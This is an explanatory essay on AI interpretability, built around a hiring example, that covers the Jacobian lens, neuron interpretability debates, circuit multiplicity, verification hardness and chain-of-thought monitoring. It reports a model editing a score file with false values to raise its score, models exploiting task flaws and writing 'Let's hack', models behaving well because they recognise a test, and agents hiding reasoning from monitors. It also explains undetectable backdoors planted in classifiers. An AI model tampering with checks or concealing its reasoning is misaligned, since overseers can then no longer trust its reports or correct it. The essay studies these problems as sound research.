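TIME reports that the same project found Claude planning a rhyme in advance. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the break between the lines, and the model wrote the second line to end with that word. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. This suggests that when the model writes "she has more relevant experience", the activations at the word "she" may already contain the reason it is about to give.

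The fixed attention pattern is a serious limitation for the warehouse job because the network relies on attention to compare two résumés in different places in the text. The graph includes the information that attention moved but does not explain why the network attended to one line of a résumé and ignored the next. The substitute also misses part of what the original neurons compute, and the graph can only mark that part as error.

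### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method with a more readable output, a list of words. It relies on the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

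An older technique, the logit lens, applies that table to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This assumes that the numbers mean the same thing throughout the network, and in early layers the result is mostly gibberish. The J-lens adds a translation from the earlier layer to the last one. To build it, the researchers measure how a small change in each number at the earlier layer affects each number at the end. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another, the slopes are 2 and 4, and the average is 3. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts:

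J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation, they compute

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's own final table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The readout is the list of highest-scoring words.

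Because the calculation includes later positions and averages over many texts, a word near the top of the list is one that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not the model says it this time. For example, when a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the list partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

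This could be a by-product of a computation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers intervened. Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern in the residual stream. The researchers measured how strongly the patterns for two words were present, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else as it was. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model answered 6 instead of 8 when "spider" was swapped for "ant".

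In another test, the researchers asked about France's capital, language, continent and currency in four separate prompts, and made the same internal swap of "France" for "China" each time. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the network kept a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should have changed one answer at most. Many parts of the network seem instead to read from one shared pattern. Measurements of the network's connections support this. Far more components read from and write to the J-lens patterns than to ordinary ones, in some places about a hundred times as many.

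Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that one theory in neuroscience uses to explain which information people can consciously access. They make no claim about whether the model experiences anything, and note that a transformer lacks some of the architecture the theory describes in brains. The work matters for the black box problem because a person can read an intermediate step and then change it with a predictable effect.

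Anthropic has begun to use the lens in audits. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6, it found a case in which the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file directly. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of intent, which is plausible, but "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for editing data, so inferring a motive from the readout requires another inference. The company has also used the lens to study whether models behave well because they recognise a test.

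Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment on the research and published their commentary with it. It also released code and a demonstration on models with public weights, so outsiders can apply the method to those models. They can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because only Anthropic has Claude's weights.

### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model and represent only a few dozen concepts at a time. To see what the rest of the network does, the researchers removed the most active of these patterns at every point in a text. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and it became worse at summarising and writing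 rhymes than a much smaller model.

One experiment separated the two kinds of processing in a single text. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network was clearly still using the fact that the text was Spanish, but by a path that the edit had not changed.

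Most of the model's processing, then, lies outside what this lens reads, and a decision about a job applicant could easily depend on that processing. Picking one of two candidates resembles a multiple-choice question, which the model can answer without the J-lens patterns. If the model weighed the applicants in several explicit steps, words such as "gap" or "experience" might appear in the readout. But a learned preference for certain names might work more like grammar, as a habit acquired from an enormous amount of text, and would not have to appear there. A readout with nothing about names would therefore not show that the applicant's name had no influence.

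The lens also has technical limits, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure. In its basic form it only covers concepts that match a single token, so "employment gap" would have to appear in pieces. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Because there are more word patterns than numbers in the residual stream, the same activation can be written as many different combinations of words. The researchers have to decide how many words a description may use, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

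### Cammarata's return to the neuron

Sparse autoencoders and the substitute networks behind attribution graphs both rest on the belief that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief as one of the researchers who published the cat-and-car neuron in 2020. He later started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

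The essay returns to the neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition network. Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate it and saw that a cat's face and the front of a car share a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, rounded shapes lower its activation.

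These extra cases are good evidence for the new interpretation, because someone who believed that the neuron detected "cats or cars" would have had no reason to expect it to respond to a pool table. However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The neuron can therefore be described as detecting either one thing or several.

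He also re-examined the circuit that the 2020 work had offered as its example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The 2020 interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. He blames InceptionV1's architecture for its messiest layers. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable.

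He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that starts with one meaning gains related meanings during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron might look like an arbitrary mixture, but someone who had followed it through training could see how each meaning led to the next.

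If he is right, researchers can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it. Nine months before his essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported supporting evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron.

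Recursive generalization is less reassuring for someone checking a hiring decision, because related meanings cause more trouble there than an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, which would confuse a researcher but wouldn't make a model unfair. Suppose a neuron that responds to warehouse work also came to respond to men's names, because the two often occurred together in the training text. The neuron would count as fairly clean, since it would have one main meaning and a related one, but the employer would need to know which of the two had made it fire.

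### Why the percentages are not comparable

According to the essay and its coverage, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable in 2023. With newer tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

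Going from 1.7% to 90% would mean comparing different models and also different units. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's activation is almost never far below zero. Neurons in many newer models compute

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

Both g and u are weighted sums of the inputs, and σ is the same squeezing function that reward models use. Since u can be negative, so can a, which means a neuron can either add its output to the residual stream or subtract it. Each sign is a separate pole, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each.

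The 1.7% and 70% figures describe the same model but use different standards. In 2023 a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the score measured how well another model could predict the neuron's activations from that description. A neuron could score badly because it responded to several unrelated things or because the models of the time wrote poor descriptions. The new figure counts neurons judged to have one main meaning, which is an easier standard to meet than predicting how strongly a neuron fires on each token. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough for this comparison, since chance alone would move the result by only about four percentage points either way.

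Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and cautions that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His software also wrongly flagged some of that neuron's activations as unrelated. The neuron was anticipating the word "boat", but the software looked only at the preceding text. In small samples he examined more closely, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He says he removed the overall score from the essay, then restored it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

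### The companion paper and the objections

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it is not a second measurement of the 90%. This model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its blocks of neurons, the "experts", for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what makes each neuron fire and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped these roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

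They also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tried to predict its behaviour from the description. This addresses the worry that the V-shape story was read into the examples afterwards, since a clever observer can find a common thread in almost any set. A judge model given the description could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is encouraging, but the comparison is lenient because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron's subject. In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

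In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read these outputs with the J-lens, so any errors in the lens would carry over to this figure. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

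One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to read, but the two uses are unrelated. A similar difficulty could arise with the second applicant. A neuron that promotes the word "experience" would be easy to read too, but it would explain how the model came to write the word, not why it chose her.

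The findings about neurons also may not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a network has much more need to compress information in the residual stream, which every layer shares, than in its neurons, and that packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference. If so, individual neurons could be fairly easy to interpret while the concepts in the residual stream remain hard to separate.

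Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition research and now heads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is largely about what counts as a single-meaning neuron, and the companion paper partly answers it by testing descriptions against behaviour.

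His worry about completeness is harder to answer. He argues that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a far-fetched case in which the neuron for pointed objects, when it fires together with a representation of socks, is part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who described the neuron and the representation correctly would still miss the plan.

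The larger the model, the more active neurons a checker has to account for at every token, even if each one is easier to describe. The pseudonymous study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the companion paper's first test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have so many more neurons.

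The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Based on its published dimensions, Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% of the poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. Nobody knows how many of them take part in a typical hiring decision. Even with a correct description of every neuron that fired on the two résumés, a checker would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to favour the second applicant.

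## The view that no reading of the network can be conclusively verified

Better tools may explain more of a network, but some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that anyone could ever prove such an explanation correct. Suppose a checker had a seemingly full account of how the model came to pick the second applicant, written in plain language and backed by experiments. The sceptics think she still could not establish that the account was correct or complete.

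### Too many steps, and steps without a human meaning

One of their arguments is older than large language models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) discusses programs that scientists use to simulate complicated systems. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, which in a simulation are roughly the steps that justify the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are like this, since "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation.

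The warehouse decision seems to fit his definition. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, or about 140 trillion if the advertisement and the two résumés come to 2,000 tokens. Even if a million people shared the work, none of them would understand the decision.

People aren't really worried about the arithmetic, because a second computer could easily check every multiplication. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it.

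In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and knowing what happened when the program ran on particular data and hardware (run transparency). A log of activations gives a developer a good deal of run transparency. Functional transparency is harder to get because developers wrote only the algorithm that guided the training, and the network learned the one that compared the applicants.

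Creel also rejects Humphreys's suggestion that speed is part of the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow as it happens, but a person can go through it afterwards. Like Jenna Burrell, she blames the mismatch between a network's calculations and human reasoning.

The mismatch could remain even if interpretability research fully succeeded. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that if researchers learned which feature of the world each unit of a network tracks, the features would probably still be complex and might look arbitrary to us. In the hiring example, the pattern behind the choice might track a blend of sentence length, number of past employers and verbs common in logistics, in proportions that match no human concept. A checker could describe the blend exactly, but it would not be "relevant experience"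 or any other reason that the two applicants would recognise.

### The reply from simplified models

Scientists rarely follow every step of the processes they understand. A temperature reading, for example, summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules, and people trust it without tracing each one.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition has a related weakness because it depends on what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large steps, such as "compare the applicants' duties", there are few enough for a person to know them all. Single additions are far too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His subject is also simulation, but the definition applies well to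 neural networks. Under it, researchers can make a network less opaque without ever making it fully transparent.

Fleisher's own reply concerns methods that explain a network with a second, simpler model. One of these, LIME, fits a linear equation to the network's behaviour around a single case. To explain the choice of the second applicant, software would alter her résumé in many small ways, record how the network's choice changed, and fit a weight to each item, such as her years of experience, her name and the gap in her employment. Critics object that this is only rationalisation, because the equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher responds that idealised models in science also misrepresent their subjects and still provide real understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other,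 but it explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside.

This is a good answer to the demand that a person follow every step, but a weaker defence of any particular explanation. Physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working because they can measure real gases at high pressures and compare the results with its predictions. Someone checking a simplified account of a hiring decision usually doesn't know where it stops being accurate. The gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules, which is harmless for most purposes, but an account of a hiring decision that leaves out the applicant's name may have left out what the checker was looking for.

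### Two routes to the same answers

Even a small network's route to a decision can be uncertain. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, A and B. A is 1 if the first applicant has warehouse experience and 0 if not, and B is the same for the second applicant. The network has to output 1 when exactly one applicant has experience, so that experience could settle the choice, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

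One route checks whether at least one applicant has experience and whether both do, then outputs 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Another checks whether only the first applicant has experience and whether only the second does, then outputs 1 if either answer is yes.

| A | B | At least one | Both | Output | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
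| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The routes give the same output for all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell them apart from outputs alone. The difference is still real, because the "only the first, only the second" route contains a step that identifies who has the experience and the other route has no such step.

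If every intermediate step were a 0 or a 1, the checker could tell which route the network takes by looking inside it. When both applicants have experience, the two intermediate steps are both 1 on one route and both 0 on the other. But activations come without labels and can take many values. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If the checker counts anything above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron stands for "at least one", but if she sets the cutoff at 1.5, it stands for "both". Neurons later in the network rule out some of these labels, because each step has to be consistent with the ones before it, but that leaves open how many readings remain.

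### Counting the readings

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for a small network. They trained it on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in all. The network is small enough for a computer to try every candidate circuit. They then applied the tests that mechanistic interpretability researchers use to judge their own explanations.

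One common strategy starts by locating a circuit. The researchers tested each candidate circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. For each one that did, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that matched the activations. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 valid labellings for each, or about 45,500 explanations of a network that computes "A or B but not both".

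The opposite strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Researchers match the algorithm's steps to groups of neurons. They then change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the activations, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

The ambiguity grew when they repeated the experiment with other small networks. The median number of explanations from the circuit strategy was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for networks with five. No network had just one. Under the other strategy, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

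However, they also found that when a network of fixed size had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates. The researchers had expected this because learning more tasks leaves a network with less spare capacity. A general-purpose model must learn many tasks, so it may be less ambiguous than its size suggests. But an experiment with four logic gates is weak evidence about a system that translates poems and compares résumés.

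Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current tests cannot guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't insist that the field needs one. They mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If researchers do want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, including a causal justification for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. They accept that the networks they studied differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger networks has to show why it would.

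*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a language model can contain several circuits with little overlap that all reproduce its behaviour on the same task. The proof relies on the fact that different sets of numbers can have nearly equal sums. Suppose five parts of a network contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a choice between two applicants, and any total above 4.5 favours the second. The parts contributing 1 and 4 are enough to pick her, and so are the parts contributing 2 and 3, though the two sets don't overlap. Larger networks have vastly more possible sets, so some are bound to have nearly equal totals.

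The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not how often a researcher would encounter them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternatives in trained language models from three families. For natural-language questions, the study tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The employer is therefore more likely to face alternatives when the last two candidates for a job are close, as they often are.

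### When a second reading matters

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. "The network compared the applicants' experience" and "the network compared years in similar posts, then overlap of duties" could both be true of one computation, at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point formally. An interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so there must be more than one. Even the circuit itself counts as an interpretation, though a useless one. The sensible question is therefore whether two interpretations are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues had tried to exclude this harmless kind of multiplicity from their count by holding the level of description fixed.

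Explanations that name different parts of a network may also be interchangeable in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that carried out identical functions in Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with up to 1.4 billion weights. If that is usual, it makes no practical difference which of these circuits an explanation names.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that have to be made when looking for a circuit, using only options that a competent researcher could defend. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The study is about explanations that a company might file with a regulator, where such a difference matters more than it would in a journal article. A company could pick the analysis that gave the most convenient circuit without breaking any methodological rule.

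Whether two readings are equivalent depends on what the reading is for, so anyone who claims equivalence has to show it for the case at hand. If two accounts both attribute the hiring decision to warehouse experience and differ only in which neurons were involved, the employer probably doesn't care about the difference. But an account that attributes the decision to the applicant's name is not equivalent for her, even if it matches the others on every résumé she has tried. As with underspecified training, agreement on the available tests may only mean that the tests never separated the two explanations. To separate them, she needs a pair of résumés on which experience favours one applicant and the name favours the other.

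Interventions can do some of this sorting, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A model copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If either A or B is deleted, the model still gives every right answer, so A alone, B alone, and both together all pass the deletion test. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A alone and B alone, which are both wrong because the model uses both copies.

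If we leave the model intact, give it the input 1, and set A to 0, the output stays at 1 because B is still 1. If A alone explained the output, the output would have changed to 0, so the experiment refutes the "A alone" explanation. The same experiment on B refutes "B alone", which leaves only the explanation with both copies.

The job decision could have this structure. Suppose A is a path through the second applicant's experience, B is a path through her name, and either is enough for the model to pick her. A checker who used only the deletion test could report the experience path, show that it reproduces the decision perfectly, and never mention the name. Setting the experience path to 0 in the intact network would reveal the omission, because the model would still pick her.

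But interventions don't always reduce the candidates to one. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed every intervention in their test. More kinds of experiment can exclude more readings, but a researcher may never be able to say that only one is left.

### Proofs about every possible input

All these experiments use particular inputs. An employer might want a guarantee that changing only an applicant's name never changes the model's choice, whatever else the résumés contain. No set of tests can provide that guarantee, but a mathematical proof could.

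Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain how such a proof works and why it is hard. They study networks whose neurons use the ReLU rule, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Their running example has two hidden neurons and an output that always equals its input. One way to build it is

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The proof covers infinitely many values of x with only two cases. If x is positive or zero, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so the output is x. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the output is 0 − (−x), which is x. In each case the network is a linear equation, which computers can solve quickly.

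Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons may need 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer method can often skip most of the cases, but Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If someone suggests a pair of résumés on which the name changes the choice, anyone can confirm it by running the model, but finding such a pair, or proving that there isn't one, may take too long to be practical.

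*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing the application very slightly. The classifier behaves normally for everyone else. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a firm can plant the backdoor so that no efficient test of the classifier's answers will find it.

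For some simple types of network, they prove the stronger result that no efficient inspection can distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly, even if the bank has all the weights and training data. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. This is a serious problem for the optimists' claim that the route must be somewhere in the record, because the backdoor is in the record too and the bank still has no efficient way to detect it.

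### How much the worst case matters

Hardness proofs concern the most difficult networks that could exist, and ordinary training may seldom produce such networks. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factor every large number, but some, such as a million, are easy to factor. The network that learned modular addition did so through ordinary training, and researchers recovered its method and checked it on every possible input.

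Katz and colleagues gave some evidence for this reply themselves. They used their program to prove several properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One property was that a network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The program could ignore many of the neurons during the search, which made the problem at least ten times smaller.

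Aircraft are an easier case, however, because the input consists of a few measurements, such as speed and course. An engineer can write "close and on a collision course" as a set of inequalities, which no one can do for "more relevant experience". The networks were also tiny compared with a current language model. And a proof of this kind is about what a network does, so it could show that names never change the choice without showing what determines it.

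The backdoor result requires a malicious trainer, and the version that withstands full inspection covers only a few simple training methods, none of which is used to build chatbots. Goldwasser and colleagues present this version as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. They also discuss defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as adding random noise to each input before it reaches the classifier, though a trainer who knows what kind of noise to expect can prepare for it.

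The appeal to ordinary training is reasonable, but it is an empirical bet, because nobody has proved that ordinary training leads to networks that are easy to inspect. An employer who uses a company's model over the internet also has to take the company's word that its training was ordinary.

### What a checker can still establish

None of the three arguments implies that all readings of a network are equally good. Méloux and colleagues' tests accepted far too many explanations, but they rejected every circuit that gave a wrong answer. The arguments do rule out certainty that an explanation that passes the tests is the only one or that it is complete. Partial knowledge is still available, and when full transparency is impossible, Creel recommends aiming for whichever kind of transparency the task needs.

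In a dispute over the warehouse job, this makes the employer's case harder to prove than the first applicant's. He suspects that his name counted against him. If a checker removes the pattern for his name, changes nothing else, and the model now picks him, he has strong evidence, and nobody needs to understand the rest of the network. To show that names played no part, the employer would have to rule out every path by which a name could have mattered, including paths nobody has thought to look for.

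## The view that a system can report its own reasoning

An employer who wants to know why a human recruiter chose someone usually asks, and accepts the answer without checking what happened in the recruiter's brain. Some researchers think people can rely on language models in a similar way. They claim that, under certain conditions, a model's words carry real information about how it reached a decision, but not that everything it says about itself is true.

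How far this holds depends on which kind of report the employer is reading. If the model works through both résumés in writing before it picks the second applicant, that text is a chain of thought. The network processes the text again as it produces the answer, so the text can be part of what causes the choice. An explanation given after the choice, such as "more relevant experience", can't have caused it, and is accurate only if the model somehow recovers the actual cause. An introspective report describes the network's internal state, such as "I was leaning towards her before I finished the second résumé", and has to depend on that state. An after-the-fact explanation might rest on introspection, or only on a guess about what a recruiter would say.

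### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The best argument for relying on a chain of thought comes from the structure of the transformer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that information inside the network moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token that the network writes, which the next run reads as input. If a task needs more sequential steps than one run allows, some intermediate results must go through the text.

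Suppose a network has three layers, and each layer can look up one link in a list of who reports to whom. Ana reports to Ben, Ben to Carla, Carla to Dev, Dev to Ella, Ella to Farid, and Farid to Gita. Someone asks who is six levels above Ana. One run gets the network only as far as Dev, so if it must answer at once, it can only guess. If it can first write "three levels up is Dev", the next run starts from Dev and reaches Gita. A reader can see this intermediate step, and changing "Dev" to another name would change the answer.

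The limit applies to steps that must follow one another, not to the total amount of work. A better-trained network of the same size could use its first layer to find who is two levels above each person, its second to find who is four levels above, and its third to combine the two and reach Gita without writing anything. This makes it hard to tell from a task how much of the reasoning a model needs to write down.

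Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation can take at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three: four pairs, then two pairs, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate

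depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

With the longest text it accepts, the model can perform at most 11,662 operations in sequence before it writes a token. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this limit, but each token the model writes allows another complete run. Over 1,000 written tokens, the sequence could reach about 11.7 million operations, with a readable token at least once every 11,662 operations.

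Complexity theory suggests that this limit on sequential operations matters. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit of practical size can solve certain problems, including a form of planning, however much it computes in parallel. Still, 11,662 sequential operations leave room for a lot of unwritten reasoning.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text teaches them to use words as people do. They also distinguish cases where a model needs to write out its reasoning from cases where it only tends to. In the second case, the model could have done the reasoning without writing it, and training could change the tendency.

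A model that writes out its reasoning for the warehouse decision probably does so from habit rather than necessity. Choosing between two applicants may take few sequential steps, and the model in the example did it without writing out any reasoning. The argument from necessity is much more useful for an AI agent that would have to plan a long cyberattack. Even then, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the agent might write down only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning.

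### What the written steps contribute

Models often write down what a monitor would want to know. Korbak and colleagues describe models that exploited flaws in a task and wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues examined cases where a model cannot do a task without its chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the observation that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

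Du and colleagues measured which written steps affect a model's final answer. They gave small open models 180 mathematics problems, stopped each solution after every step, and let the model finish it 50 times from there. They counted a step as important if the share of runs reaching the original answer jumped after it. In one geometry solution, a line about a possible error in the problem's set-up did not change that share, while a similar line about the position of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%.

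On the hardest competition problems, almost every solution had at least one step that shifted the odds by more than ten percentage points. Such solutions were less common on easier problems. This fits the idea that written reasoning affects the outcome more when a task is hard.

Another of their results seems to point the other way. With "thinking" mode turned on, the right answer was likely from the first step in 61% of one model's solutions, up from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved" before the response begins. That seems too strong, because the model could still write out the rest of its working in each of the 50 continuations. Similarly, someone who is good at long division on paper is likely to get the right answer, but may not be able to do it without the paper. The method can show where in a solution the right answer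 becomes likely, but not whether the model could have reached it without the written working.

They also tested whether other language models could pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone. These models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the achievable accuracy. Special training helped much less with solutions that ended in a correct answer than with those that ended in a wrong one. If the model's written reasoning mentions ten facts about the applicants, the employer may not be able to tell which one determined its decision.

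OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* responds to such doubts by arguing that most practical purposes depend on how much an observer can identify from the text and don't require full faithfulness. This standard is sensible for catching a cheating agent, because one incriminating sentence may be enough. It helps less in the hiring dispute, because written reasoning that never mentions names would not clear the employer.

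Current models also seem to have difficulty deliberately leaving something out of their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested instructions such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", and found that models follow them less well in their reasoning than in their answers. But an instruction in a prompt influences a model less than training does.

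### Asking for the reason afterwards

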